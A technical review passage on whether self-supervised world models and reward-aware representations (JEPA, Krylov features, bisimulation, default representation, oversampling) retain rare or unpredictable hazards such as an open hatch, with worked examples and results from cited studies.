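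Reward labels did improve accuracy, which was 0.72 with labels on 1% of the 20,000 training transitions, 0.77 with 2% and 1.00 with 5%. Labels on 2% were enough to exceed 0.75, the threshold above which Pendharkar counts a feature as kept, but a robot that misread a traffic light 23% of the time would not be safe. These labels were unusually informative because every reward depended on the cue. By contrast, if the hatch is open in 0.1% of transitions, 1,000 randomly chosen labels would include about one example of an open hatch.

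Pendharkar's introduction describes controllable, relevant features as the easy case that every objective keeps, but the plain and action-conditioned JEPAs scored 0.51 on them (first column of the table). The agent's action changes such a feature in a fixed way, so a predictor that receives the action should be able to predict it. So Pendharkar's explanation, unpredictability, can't be the only reason that the action-conditioned JEPA lost the feature. The predictable background may also have crowded out the patch, as fixed backgrounds crowded out the moving dot in the experiments of Sobal and colleagues.

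The experiment used tiny synthetic images and three training runs per setting. Pendharkar presents it as proof that this failure can happen, and doesn't estimate how often it happens in natural video or determine whether it affects large pretrained models.

### How one feature can help predict another

Levy and colleagues accept this result but object to judging each feature by its own predictability. They argue that training selects a whole set of features and that an unpredictable feature can belong to the best set.

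Their argument uses *entropy*, written $H$, to measure uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a known value has 0 bits. The *mutual information* $I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$ is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$.

Let $Z_t$ be the representation at time $t$, with $k$ features. Suppose that the regulariser forces every encoder's outputs into the same distribution $P$, as SIGReg tries to do. Then $H(Z_{t+1})$ equals $H(P)$ for every encoder. Suppose also that the best predictor's errors are Gaussian, with variance $\sigma$ in each feature. The squared error is then $k\sigma$, and

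$$I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = H(P) - \tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that comes from rounding. Only $\sigma$ depends on the encoder, so the encoder with the smallest prediction error also has the greatest mutual information between its present and next outputs.

Now let $S$ be the set of all features that can be read from the representation, and $Y_t(S)$ their values. The representation determines these values and they determine the representation, so both carry the same information. Training therefore selects

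$$S^\star \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

A set is feasible if its entropy is exactly $H(P)$ and some encoder can represent all of it. The *predictive closure*, as Levy and colleagues call it, is the feasible set whose present values come closest to determining its own next values.

If $X_t$ is the whole present observation, maximising this mutual information is the same as minimising

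$$H\big(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_t\big) + I\big(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_t(S)\big).$$

The first term is *aleatoric uncertainty*, the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even given the whole image. The second is *predictive leakage*, information in the image that would help predict those values but is missing from the set. Adding a random light to the set always increases the first term. If the set already includes a cyclist who obeys the light, adding the light also reduces the second.

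Suppose the representation has room for 2 bits. The light shows red or green at random at each step, and its present colour determines whether the cyclist rides or stops at the next. There are also several clouds, each with a two-valued feature that keeps its value with probability 0.8. The terms, in bits, are:

| Features kept | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
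| Cyclist and light | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Cyclist and a cloud | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Light and a cloud | 1.72 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Two clouds | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Two details of a fixed background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the background, the best pair of features is the cyclist and the light, although the light is the least predictable feature in the scene. If we ranked features by how well each predicts its own next value, we would keep two clouds instead, because the light and the cyclist don't predict their own next values at all.

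The last row shows that controlling traffic does not always keep the light in the representation. Any set that contains the random light has at least 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty, however much traffic the light controls. If a scene has enough perfectly predictable detail to fill the representation, that detail has a total of 0 and is kept instead. Pendharkar's wave pattern may have been this kind of detail, so adding a cyclist who obeyed the cue might not have kept the cue in the representation.

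Part of this effect already appears in the linear spectral theory. The light's eigenvalue is 0, but the link from the light to the cyclist has singular value 1, as does the link from a warning to a fall in the earlier example. Levy and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear predictors and to competition between sets.

Their proof assumes Gaussian errors, but the errors in predicting a cyclist who either rides or stops aren't Gaussian. Without that assumption, reducing the prediction loss only raises a lower bound on the mutual information, so the loss and the mutual information can favour different features. If each cloud keeps its value with probability 0.87, two clouds leave 1.11 bits of uncertainty, while the cyclist and light leave 1.00, so mutual information still favours the cyclist and light. But if each feature has unit variance, the squared prediction error is 0.90 for the two clouds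 and 1 for the cyclist and light, so training on squared error would favour the clouds.

### Three tests of which features survive

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of collages made from small photographs. Their JEPA used SIGReg and a representation of only three numbers, so the features had to compete for space. Unless noted below, they trained each setting three times and used nonlinear probes to measure what the representation kept.

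The first test used two photographs and a traffic light. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$, the light's present colour determined which one was replaced, and otherwise a coin flip did. The light's next colour was always random. A model that knew the present colour had a probability of $(1+q)/2$ of correctly predicting which photograph would be replaced, from 50% at $q = 0$ to 100% at $q = 1$.

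As $q$ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the probe read the light more accurately. The light covered 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 0.4%, while Pendharkar's patch covered 6% of a much smaller image. At $q = 1$, the model's prediction was closer to the real next frame than to an impossible alternative in 77.1% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

This supports the central claim that usefulness to other features can help an unpredictable feature survive. But the light had little predictable detail to compete with, because each photograph had only a 50% chance of lasting through a step and the rest of the image was black. Nobody seems to have tested a useful random light against a detailed, predictable background.

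The second test used two pairs of photographs, A/B and C/D. In the next frame, each position showed either a copy of the other photograph in its pair or a new photograph. The copying probabilities within A/B were 1 and 0.6, and the probability of copying D to C was 0.9. Levy and colleagues raised only the probability of copying C to D, from 0.6 to 1. The representation shifted from A/B to C/D in all three runs, although A/B had not changed. Hazard features could disappear in the same way if a designer added sensors for an unrelated but very predictable process.

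In the third test, A/B competed with a larger group of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs that were copied around a cycle. The larger group had a higher average copying probability, 0.93 compared with 0.85 for A/B. But its photographs became harder to read with each increase in the group's size, and with 16 photographs, A/B was better represented in all three runs. With a weaker SIGReg penalty, this happened in only one run of three. A light at a crowded junction might be lost for a similar reason, if the traffic that makes it useful takes more space than the representation has.

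### Steering the encoder indirectly

Two further tests used the pairs A/B and C/D to see whether designers could influence the selection. In the first, the encoder also had to keep enough information to reconstruct a coarse 4-by-4 version of photograph C. At the largest of four reconstruction weights, the probes detected D almost as accurately as C for every copying probability, although the extra loss did not include D. A and B became harder to detect. Levy and colleagues ran each setting of this test only once.

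If this carries over to real scenes, a designer who can't label traffic lights could add a loss for predicting cyclists' movements, and the encoder might keep the state of the light because it helps predict those movements. The designer would need to check whether the encoder had dropped other hazards to make room for it.

In the second test, the predictor received C directly through a separate encoder. Photograph D became easier to read from the main representation when the probability of copying C to D was 0.75 or more, but harder at 0.6. The model also predicted better, identifying the real next frame in 95.4% of cases, up from 92.2%, at a copying probability of 0.85. However, A always became easier to read, while B usually became harder. The theory doesn't explain this difference because it only gives a value for A and B as a pair.

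Side information of this kind favours features that the information helps predict, so it can't help a model keep a truly random light. An agent's action is also side information, and Levy and colleagues infer that action-conditioned JEPAs should favour features that the agent affects, but they didn't test this with real actions. Pendharkar's action-conditioned JEPA didn't keep such features, though the predictable background may again be the reason.

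### A lamp, a traffic light and a brief obstacle

The two accounts give different answers only when an unpredictable feature affects something else that the encoder keeps:

| Hazard | Each feature judged by its own predictability | Sets of features judged together |
|---|---|---|
| A warning lamp that changes at random and affects nothing else in view | Dropped | Dropped |
| A random light that governs traffic | Dropped | Kept if the traffic is kept and no more predictable set fills the representation |
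| An obstacle that appears without warning for one frame | Dropped | Dropped unless something else in view reacts to it |

On either account, prediction alone does not train the encoder to keep the lamp feature. A designer would have to add reward labels, labels for the lamp, or recordings in which a competent agent responds to it. The lamp is like Pendharkar's cue, which affected only a reward that never appeared in the images. Physical hazards, however, often have visible effects. If the lamp warns that the floor is about to give way and the recordings include falls, the lamp helps predict what the camera will see, but recordings of a cautious robot may contain no falls.

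The accounts disagree about the random traffic light, but a real traffic light doesn't change at random in every frame. If it changes every 30 seconds and the camera records 10 frames per second, the light keeps its colour from one frame to the next with probability 299/300. Its colour has an eigenvalue of about 0.993, so both accounts would class it as highly predictable. A cyclist's sudden hand signal or a pedestrian's glance at the road would be a better real-world example of the dispute.

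Most brief obstacles last longer than one frame. If a ball rolls into the road, its path afterwards may be predictable even if its arrival was not. A set that includes the ball's position and velocity could predict its next position. But an encoder that sees one image at a time can't measure velocity, so even the motion of a ball that follows fixed rules is partly random given what the encoder sees. If a cyclist in view brakes for the ball, the set-level account gives a further reason to keep the ball in the representation. If only the robot needs to brake, the recordings may contain no such reaction.

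Neither paper tested rare hazards. Suppose a lamp comes on at random in 0.1% of frames, and a fall always follows. Knowing the lamp's state removes only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty per frame. Representing the lamp also takes about 0.011 bits, so it is as useful per bit as the random traffic light. But the total gain is tiny, and training might not find it.

### Later work on unpredictable features

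As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply to *Predictive Closure*, in which Levy and colleagues assume that every encoder matches the regulariser's target distribution exactly. In recent work by Xu, however, the match was imperfect, and encoders kept random detail to improve it. The simplest example has two scenes, each with two randomly changing versions, and an encoder that outputs a single number. Any encoder that ignores the versions has a loss above 0.417, while one that outputs 0.1 and 1.3 for one scene and −0.1 and −1.3 for the other has a loss below 0.369. An encoder could therefore keep the random warning lamp in some cases where both accounts imply that it would be dropped.

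A feature that survives in this way may still not be usable. In Xu's experiments, every trained encoder gave different outputs for all four combinations of scene and version, but the smallest difference was about $10^{-15}$. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would hide a difference that small from any later part of the system.

Other researchers have changed the predictor so that it can make more than one prediction from the same input. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give the example of a photograph in which the hidden region beside a parked car might contain a fire hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. Their predictor receives an extra random variable $z$. During training, one network produces a distribution for $z$ with access to the hidden region, and a second network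 learns to predict that distribution from the visible part alone. The loss is the prediction error plus $\beta$ times a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. At test time, different samples of $z$ give different predictions.

This could reduce the training penalty for keeping a random light. For a coin-flip feature with unit variance, an ordinary predictor has a squared error of 1. If $z$ carries the light's next colour, that error can fall to almost zero, but the second term rises to at least $0.69\beta$. A small $\beta$ therefore reduces the pressure to drop the light, but doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested the method on still images and found that it improved on the standard JEPA and gave useful estimates of its uncertainty. They didn't test whether the encoder kept more of the unpredictable features, or use the method to control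 an agent.

*EpicWorldModel* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning. If a robot can't see inside a closed drawer, a model that predicts only one possible content may lead it to a plan that fails. The method instead generates several possible futures and balances reaching the goal against exploring to find out which is real. A planner like this could prepare for both colours of a light, but it would still have to identify the current colour when the robot arrives.

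*CF-JEPA* (2026) divides LeWorldModel's representation into one part for what the agent controls and another for exogenous features, which it doesn't control. In tests with irrelevant visual distractions, it was the only model that didn't collapse. But the method assumes that the uncontrollable part of the scene never affects the controllable part. A robot falling into an open hatch violates that assumption. So does a person working next to the robot, a case the paper leaves to future work.

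## Do reward-aware representations keep hazards?

Pendharkar's reward-grounded JEPA met the paper's threshold for keeping an unpredictable cue even when only 2% of transitions had reward labels. Several other methods also put reward or cost into the representation. This lets the size of the harm affect what an encoder keeps, which no purely predictive objective does. The difficult case is a hazard that the agent has entered once or never.

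### Features computed from the reward

For a fixed policy, the value function is the sum

$$v = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \dots,$$

where $r$ lists the reward in each state. Petrik (2007), in *An Analysis of Laplacian Methods for Value Function Approximation in MDPs*, proposed using the terms $r, Pr, P^2r, \dots$ as features. Together they form a *Krylov basis*. The first feature is the reward itself, the second is the expected reward one step later, and so on.

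Take the two-room robot with the brief hazard, a reward of −100 at the hatch and 0 in both rooms. With the states in the order A, B, H,

$$r = (0,\, 0,\, -100), \qquad Pr = (-0.1,\, -0.1,\, 0).$$

The first feature distinguishes the hatch from the rooms, however short or rare the visits are. Together the two features reproduce the value function exactly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are −9.9 in the rooms and −109.8 at the hatch. The two leading eigenvectors gave −10.0 in all three states.

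Petrik's analysis also explains why eigenvalues alone rank features badly here. If the reward contains an amount $c_j$ of the unit-length eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, that eigenvector contributes $c_j/(1-\gamma\lambda_j)$ to the value function. Ranking by $\lambda_j$ is right only if the amounts $c_j$ are about equal. For the hatch penalty, the contributions are 99.8 in size for the hazard feature, 17.3 for the constant and 0 for the room feature, so the hazard feature ranks first. However, Petrik knew of no standard algorithm that efficiently finds the eigenvectors with the largest contributions.

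Petrik compared the methods on a grid with two 10-by-10 rooms. One reward was perpendicular to the top 190 eigenvectors, so none of them helped represent it. This kind of reward was the hardest for the Laplacian method, but for all the other methods it was the easiest of the three tested. For a smooth reward with $\gamma = 0.99$, eigenvectors did better than the plain Krylov basis with up to 10 features and worse with more.

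A neural network can learn such features without a transition matrix. *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghosh and Bellemare, 2020) shows that a network learns a Krylov representation if it trains to predict the rewards at each of the next $d$ steps. Ignoring a hazard then increases the training loss by an amount that depends on the size of the hazard's penalty. In the two-room example, ignoring the hatch adds about 10 to the mean squared error for the immediate reward, while ignoring a reward of +1 for being in room B adds only 0.25. But if the designer limits all rewards to between −1 and 1, as is common in game-playing agents, ignoring the hatch adds only 0.001, and the network may well leave the hatch out of its representation.

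Krylov features can also miss a hazard that is many steps away. If the hatch lies at the end of a corridor and the robot always drives towards it, the first ten Krylov features are all zero ten steps before the hatch. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the true value there is about −35, but any weighted sum of those features is 0. Ghosh and Bellemare similarly warn that stable learning may need a prohibitively large basis when rewards are sparse and far apart in time.

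If the designer supplies $r$ as a formula, $r$ marks the hatch before the robot has entered it. But $Pr$ stays at zero in the rooms until the data include a fall, so the robot can't tell which states lead to the hatch. If the robot has to learn $r$ from experience, a hatch it has never entered has no effect on any of the features.

### Penalties that act as walls

Lakshmi Narayanan, Maity and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards*, kept eigenvectors but changed the random walk that they come from. In their version, the walk moves from state $s$ to a neighbour $s'$ with probability

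$$w(s,s') = \frac{e^{\beta R(s')}}{\sum_{s''} e^{\beta R(s'')}},$$

where the sum runs over all neighbours of $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly rewards matter. The walk therefore tends to avoid penalised states. In an open grid, putting negative rewards where walls had been gave leading eigenvectors like those of the grid with real walls.

The new features helped an agent learn. In a grid with one goal, using four features, the total value of the learned policy over all states was 1,660, compared with 1,132 for ordinary proto-value functions and 1,887 for the best policy. In ten grids with randomly placed "mines", with penalties of 1 to 5 points, the new features did better in nine.

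But a feature that treats a hazard as a wall describes the space around the hazard and may not describe the hazard itself. A row of mines across a room creates a bottleneck, which the leading eigenvectors capture, but a single mine in an open room hardly changes the connections between the other cells.

This weighting can even make a representation drop a lasting hazard. Suppose we apply it with $\beta = 0.1$ to the transition probabilities of the two-room example, with a reward of −100 at the hatch. Staying in the hatch also leads to a penalised state, so the probability of staying falls from 0.99 to about 0.0045. The hazard feature's eigenvalue falls by the same amount, so a two-feature representation drops the hazard, which it would have kept without the reward.

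### The default representation

The successor representation adds up the paths from one state to another and gives less weight to longer ones. The *default representation*, which comes from neuroscience, gives less weight to costlier ones. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the two as

$$M(s,s') = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,\gamma^{\text{steps}(\tau)}, \qquad Z(s,s') = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}.$$

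Here $\tau$ is a path from $s$ to $s'$, $P(\tau)$ is its probability under a *default policy*, usually random movement, and $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along it. The rewards must be negative except in states that end the episode. The agent also pays a cost for departing from the default policy, and $\lambda$ sets its size. As a matrix,

$$Z = \big[\operatorname{diag}(e^{-r/\lambda}) - P\big]^{-1}.$$

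If every state has the same reward, $Z$ and $M$ have the same eigenvectors. Where rewards differ, $Z$ can make a hazard stand out. Suppose the two-room robot receives a reward of −1 for each step in a room and −20 for each step in the brief hazard, and $\lambda = 1.3$. The top eigenvector of the successor representation is constant. The top eigenvector of $Z$ is proportional to $(1,\, 1,\, 2\times10^{-7})$, or $(0,\, 0,\, -15.4)$ after taking logarithms, as Tse and colleagues do. This single feature identifies the hazard, and its value there barely depends on how often the robot falls in, but it doesn't distinguish the two rooms.

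Tse and colleagues tested the representation in four ways:

- **Reward shaping.** They used the top eigenvector to give a learning agent extra rewards in four grids. Each step cost 1, or 20 on a red tile, and the shortest route to the goal crossed red tiles. The agent learned to go around them and earned significantly more than agents with shaping from the successor representation or no shaping. The successor representation led agents along the shortest route.
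- **Exploration with learned behaviours.** An agent repeatedly learned a behaviour from the top eigenvector and used it to collect more data. Compared with the same procedure for the successor representation, it avoided red tiles better but visited slightly fewer states, because it took detours.
- **Exploration bonuses.** The size of a state's row in $Z$ served as a signal of how often the agent had been there. In RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, the total reward was about 2.96 million, compared with 1.21 million for the successor representation and 25,000 for an agent with no bonus. In SixArms the averages were 3.52 million, 1.07 million and 265,000, but the confidence intervals were too wide to separate the first two.
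- **Transfer.** When only the rewards at the end of an episode changed, the agent could compute the best new policy directly, whereas successor features could only combine policies that it had stored.

The first two tests are good evidence that the representation helps an agent avoid known penalties. All four tests used small environments in which the algorithm could list every state. Tse and colleagues also report numerical problems because the entries of $Z$ become extremely small.

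If the penalty at the hatch changes, the agent has to relearn $Z$, which depends on the rewards along the way, but not the successor representation. If the hatch moves, the transition probabilities change and the agent has to relearn both. A hazard the agent has never visited is a bigger problem. In the second test, the algorithm assigns unvisited states the value 0 after taking logarithms. If the eigenvector has unit length, no visited state can have a value above 0, so an unvisited hatch scores at least as well as the safest known state.

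The formula also gives too little weight to accidents that happen by chance. The value of a state is $\lambda \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}]$, where the average is over paths to the end of the episode. This is the entropic risk measure with the sign of $\theta$ reversed, so it favours gambles. With $\lambda = 1.3$, a 0.001 chance of losing 1,000 lowers the value by only 0.0013, although the expected loss is 1. This happens because the theory lets the agent shift any transition probability, including the probability of an accident, in return for a deduction from its reward. Tse and colleagues call the representation risk-averse, which is true for penalties that the agent can avoid by choosing a different action, but not for chance accidents.

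### Bisimulation distance

Another approach specifies how far apart two states should be in the representation. Two states are *bisimilar* if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. The *bisimulation distance* measures how far a pair is from this. For a fixed policy,

$$d(s,t) = |r(s) - r(t)| + \gamma\, W_d(P_s, P_t),$$

where $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the probabilities of the next state from $s$ and $t$. The term $W_d$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest cost of turning one set of probabilities into the other if moving probability between two states costs their distance $d$. The encoder trains so that distances between representations match $d$.

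In the two-room example with a penalty of 100 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance from either room to the brief hazard is 100.1. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues could not separate the hatch from a doorway that leads to the same next states. This distance does separate them, because the first term is 100 even though the second is zero. The distance between the two rooms is 0 because the robot has the same prospects in each. If being in room B earns +1, that distance rises to 5.2.

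*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) builds on a proof that the values of two states can't differ by more than their bisimulation distance. An exact bisimulation representation therefore never merges a hazard with a state of different value, however rarely the agent visits the hazard.

However, "value" here means value under the current policy. Suppose the robot stands in front of a hatch that may be open or shut, and its policy never drives forward from there. Both situations then lead to the same rewards and the same future, so their distance is 0. If the robot drives forward one time in a thousand, the expected immediate penalties differ by only 0.1. The representation therefore separates an open hatch from a shut one less as the policy becomes more careful. An older definition avoids this by taking the largest difference over all actions,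 but it is hard to compute when there are many actions, and it requires knowing what happens when the robot drives forward.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a related limit, that no distance between states can exceed a fixed multiple of the largest reward difference under the policy. If the agent has seen no differences in reward, every distance is zero and the representation collapses. An earlier bisimulation method did badly on a pole-balancing task when they shrank the rewarded range of angles to 1% of its normal size. Limiting the length of the representation vectors fixed this, but when they added distracting noise, the agent also needed extra rewards for unpredictable transitions.

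*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) instead replaces the true reward difference with a predicted one. Its theorem guarantees nonzero distances on average in regions without rewards, because the predictions contain random error. This prevents collapse, but random error doesn't indicate which unrewarded states are dangerous.

Training from a fixed dataset adds another difficulty, because the loss can be zero on every recorded pair of states while some distances are wrong. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, two states have zero reward and lead to states missing from the data. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the encoder could place the first pair 9 apart and the missing pair 10 apart. The loss would be zero because $9 = 0 + 0.9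 \times 10$, even if the true distance is 0.

If one of the missing states is a hazard, such as the bottom of the hatch with its reward of −100, the true distance between the first pair may be 90 or more. An encoder that gives both pairs a distance of 0 also has zero loss. Zang and colleagues improved results on two sets of benchmarks by changing the training rule and rescaling the rewards, but such changes can't recover a penalty missing from the dataset.

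### A bisimulation method without rewards

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, brought bisimulation to JEPA world models in order to stop them from encoding irrelevant backgrounds. They started from DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a large, frozen image network, and added a small encoder that compresses those features about tenfold. Its extra loss pushes the distance between two representations towards

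$$\gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|,$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the representations, $a$ and $a'$ the recorded actions and $T$ the predictor. There is no reward term. Toso and colleagues removed it deliberately, because JEPAs train without rewards so that the same model can serve many tasks.

Without rewards, the method loses bisimulation's main advantage for hazards. The doorway and the hatch lead to the same next states, so nothing in the formula separates them. In fact, nothing in the formula separates any states. Suppose the predictions are accurate and all distances match their targets. The largest distance, $D$, then equals $\gamma$ times another distance, which is at most $D$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $D$ must be 0.

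Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse with variance and covariance penalties. These penalties and the prediction loss therefore determine which states keep distinct representations. After a warm-up period, they exempt the direction in which the representations vary most from the penalties, because it mainly reflected the background in their navigation task. If that direction also encoded a hazard, the exemption would make the hazard easier to lose.

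The method did achieve its purpose. Toso and colleagues changed the background colours or added moving dots at test time, and measured how much success fell relative to the usual background:

| Task and model | Success with usual background | Average relative drop after visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% |
| Maze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% |
| Maze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% (a gain) |
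| Block pushing with 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% |
| Block pushing with 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% |

None of these tests included a hazard. The moving dots never touched the agent, so ignoring them was correct. Toso and colleagues also trained a reward predictor in the navigation task. Its error quickly fell to nearly zero, so they concluded that rewards supplied little extra information. That may hold for reaching a goal in a maze, but the result is little evidence about an environment where two states look and behave alike and only one is harmful.

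### Predicting the end of an episode

Many simulators end an episode when the agent dies or crashes, which provides a training signal even without a designed penalty. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict how close they were to the end. At step $i$, the target is

$$y_i = \frac{i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the average length of the last 100 episodes. The squared prediction error becomes an extra term in the loss and so helps to train the encoder.

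The agents did about as well as, or better than, the same agents without the extra term on six Atari games and a walking task. They also learned faster and reached better policies in Pommerman, a game where agents often die from their own bombs. These results concern game scores, so they don't show whether the encoder represented dangers better.

The target is a poor label for rare hazards. It is the same for reaching a goal and falling through a hatch, since both end the episode. Because $N$ is an average, the target can also be low for an early death. If episodes usually last 400 steps and the robot falls at step 40, the target at the moment of the fall is 0.1, while a safe state at step 360 has a target of 0.9. Kartal and colleagues first tried using each episode's actual length instead of an average, which would give the fall a target of 1, but found no significant improvement.

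A separate label for harmful endings would avoid both problems, but the classes would be very unbalanced if falls were rare. Kartal and colleagues chose a gradual target partly because it produces a useful signal at every step.

### World models with a separate safety cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer measures harm as a cost, separate from reward. The agent maximises reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. A common method subtracts $\mu$ times the predicted cost from the objective, raising $\mu$ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

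*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this to robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into actions. The policy trains inside a world model that predicts video, so its collisions don't damage a real robot. SafeDojo estimates reward and cost separately, and aims to increase task success while reducing collision risk.

The separate cost gives hazards their own training signal, but practice in a world model helps only with hazards the model can simulate. If the predicted video never shows an open hatch, the simulated agent never falls in, and the estimated cost stays at zero. As with SafeDSR, a budget on the expected cost can also permit a rare, severe hazard. While the average cost stays below the budget, $\mu$ falls towards zero and the cost stops influencing the policy.

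*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a planner that is cautious about costs the agent hasn't yet learned. When the cost function is unknown, the planner adds two terms to the predicted cost, one for uncertainty about the cost and one for uncertainty about what will happen next. It can therefore assign a high cost to an unfamiliar state before anything bad has happened there. The safety proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. An encoder that gives an open hatch and a familiar shut one the same representation would break this assumption, because the model's uncertainty estimates would be equally low for both.

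### Harms outside the reward

All the methods that use rewards or costs depend on someone or something recording the harm. If the designer forgets to penalise falls, the hatch has a reward of 0 and the Krylov basis no longer marks it. The bisimulation distance between the hatch and the doorway also becomes 0, so the training objective pushes their representations together. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong acknowledge that removing apparently irrelevant information could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios". The risk-aware successor features of Gimelfarb and colleagues also depend on recorded harm, since the method was given a ready-made feature for each failure.

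Features built for one reward may also fail for another. When the only reward is the penalty at the hatch, $r$ and $Pr$ don't separate the rooms, and neither does the bisimulation distance. A robot trained this way could avoid the hatch, but it would need new features to learn to deliver parcels to room B.

Petrik's *augmented Krylov* method reduces this problem by combining a few leading eigenvectors, which describe the environment regardless of the reward, with Krylov vectors for the current reward. In the two-room example, the constant, the room feature and $r$ together distinguish all three states and can express any reward. In a larger environment, $r$ is still only one feature and marks every penalised state, but it gives hazards with equal penalties the same value. A harm that the reward omits is still represented only if it lasts long enough for the eigenvectors to capture it.

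## Can sampling, capacity or a surprise signal make up for a lost feature?

If nobody has recorded the harm, a designer can still change which examples the model trains on, how many features it has and how far ahead it predicts. The robot can also use prediction errors as a surprise signal while it runs. None of these measures needs a reward. Oversampling suits hazards that the robot seldom encounters, extra features and a different time step suit brief hazards, and a surprise signal suits events that the model did not expect.

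### Oversampling and importance weights

Suppose the two-room robot has recorded 10,000 steps that start in a room, and in 10 of them its wheel drops into the hatch. We now train on each of those 10 steps a hundred times as often. Their share of the training examples rises from 0.1% to

$$\frac{100 \times 10}{9{,}990 + 100 \times 10} \approx 9.1\%.$$

If all examples have similar errors, the share of the loss from examples where the wheel drops in rises by the same amount. But the model also learns from these examples how often the wheel drops in, so its estimate of the chance becomes 9.1% per step. A robot that used this estimate to plan might not move at all.

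*Importance weights* correct the bias by counting each oversampled example for less. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) uses them for agents that store past transitions and train on some more often than others. A transition's error is multiplied by

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of stored transitions, $P(i)$ is the probability of drawing transition $i$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In the hatch example:

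| Training | Hatch steps' share of the loss | Learned chance of dropping in |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hundredfold, no correction ($\beta = 0$) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Hundredfold, partial correction ($\beta = 0.5$) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hundredfold, full correction ($\beta = 1$) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The two columns match because the same weights determine both. With full correction, the average loss is the same as before oversampling, and the only gain is steadier training. Most batches of 256 examples used to contain no hatch steps, and a batch now contains about 23 with small weights. *Prioritized Experience Replay* raises $\beta$ to 1 only at the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias does little harm before then.

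A designer can avoid this trade-off by oversampling situations instead of outcomes. If we repeat every step taken in front of an open hatch in the training data, whether or not the robot fell, the estimated chance of a fall from that situation stays correct. This works only if the encoder distinguishes an open hatch from a shut one. If both have the same representation, the predictor averages over them and overestimates the danger again.

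Oversampling also does little for brief hazards. If we repeat every transition into and out of the brief hazard a hundred times, its eigenvalue moves from −0.001 to about −0.09, but the room feature's is still 0.82, so a two-feature representation still drops the hazard. Oversampling can't help with the lasting hazard in about 90% of datasets of 10,000 steps, because they contain no examples of it to repeat.

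Repeating examples also requires a way to choose them. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) uses class labels to weight each class of example by the inverse square root of its frequency, which would give a class with 0.1% of the data about 3% of the loss. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) works without class labels by favouring experiences that the model has trained on least or predicts worst. *PROWL* (2026) also uses the world model's prediction error to choose what to train on.

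Prediction error can set the wrong replay priority in two ways. Camera noise is unpredictable, so it can keep a high priority forever. If a JEPA's encoder does not represent the hatch, an open hatch causes no error in the representation, so the method does not prioritize replaying it.

### Collisions missing from driving data

In driving, the examples can be hard to get in the first place. Zeng and Dong (2026) note in their survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, that safety-critical interactions are sparse in driving logs and that simulators differ from real roads.

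*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, adds that drivers nearly always escape the dangerous situations recorded in logs. Oversampling near misses from these logs would therefore reinforce a model's expectation that such situations end safely.

The team tested this with 100 dashcam recordings that all ended in a collision. Each world model received one image and the car's actual path from that point, and generated a video of what would follow. Starting half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. In the other videos, the car often slowed down or left the given path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In one video, a van in the car's way vanished.

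The team then trained a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and footage from an accident dataset. This model produced a collision in 86% of the same cases. It also gave a few more false alarms on safe clips from the accident dataset, producing a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for the other two models. On ordinary driving footage, no model produced a collision more than 1% of the time.

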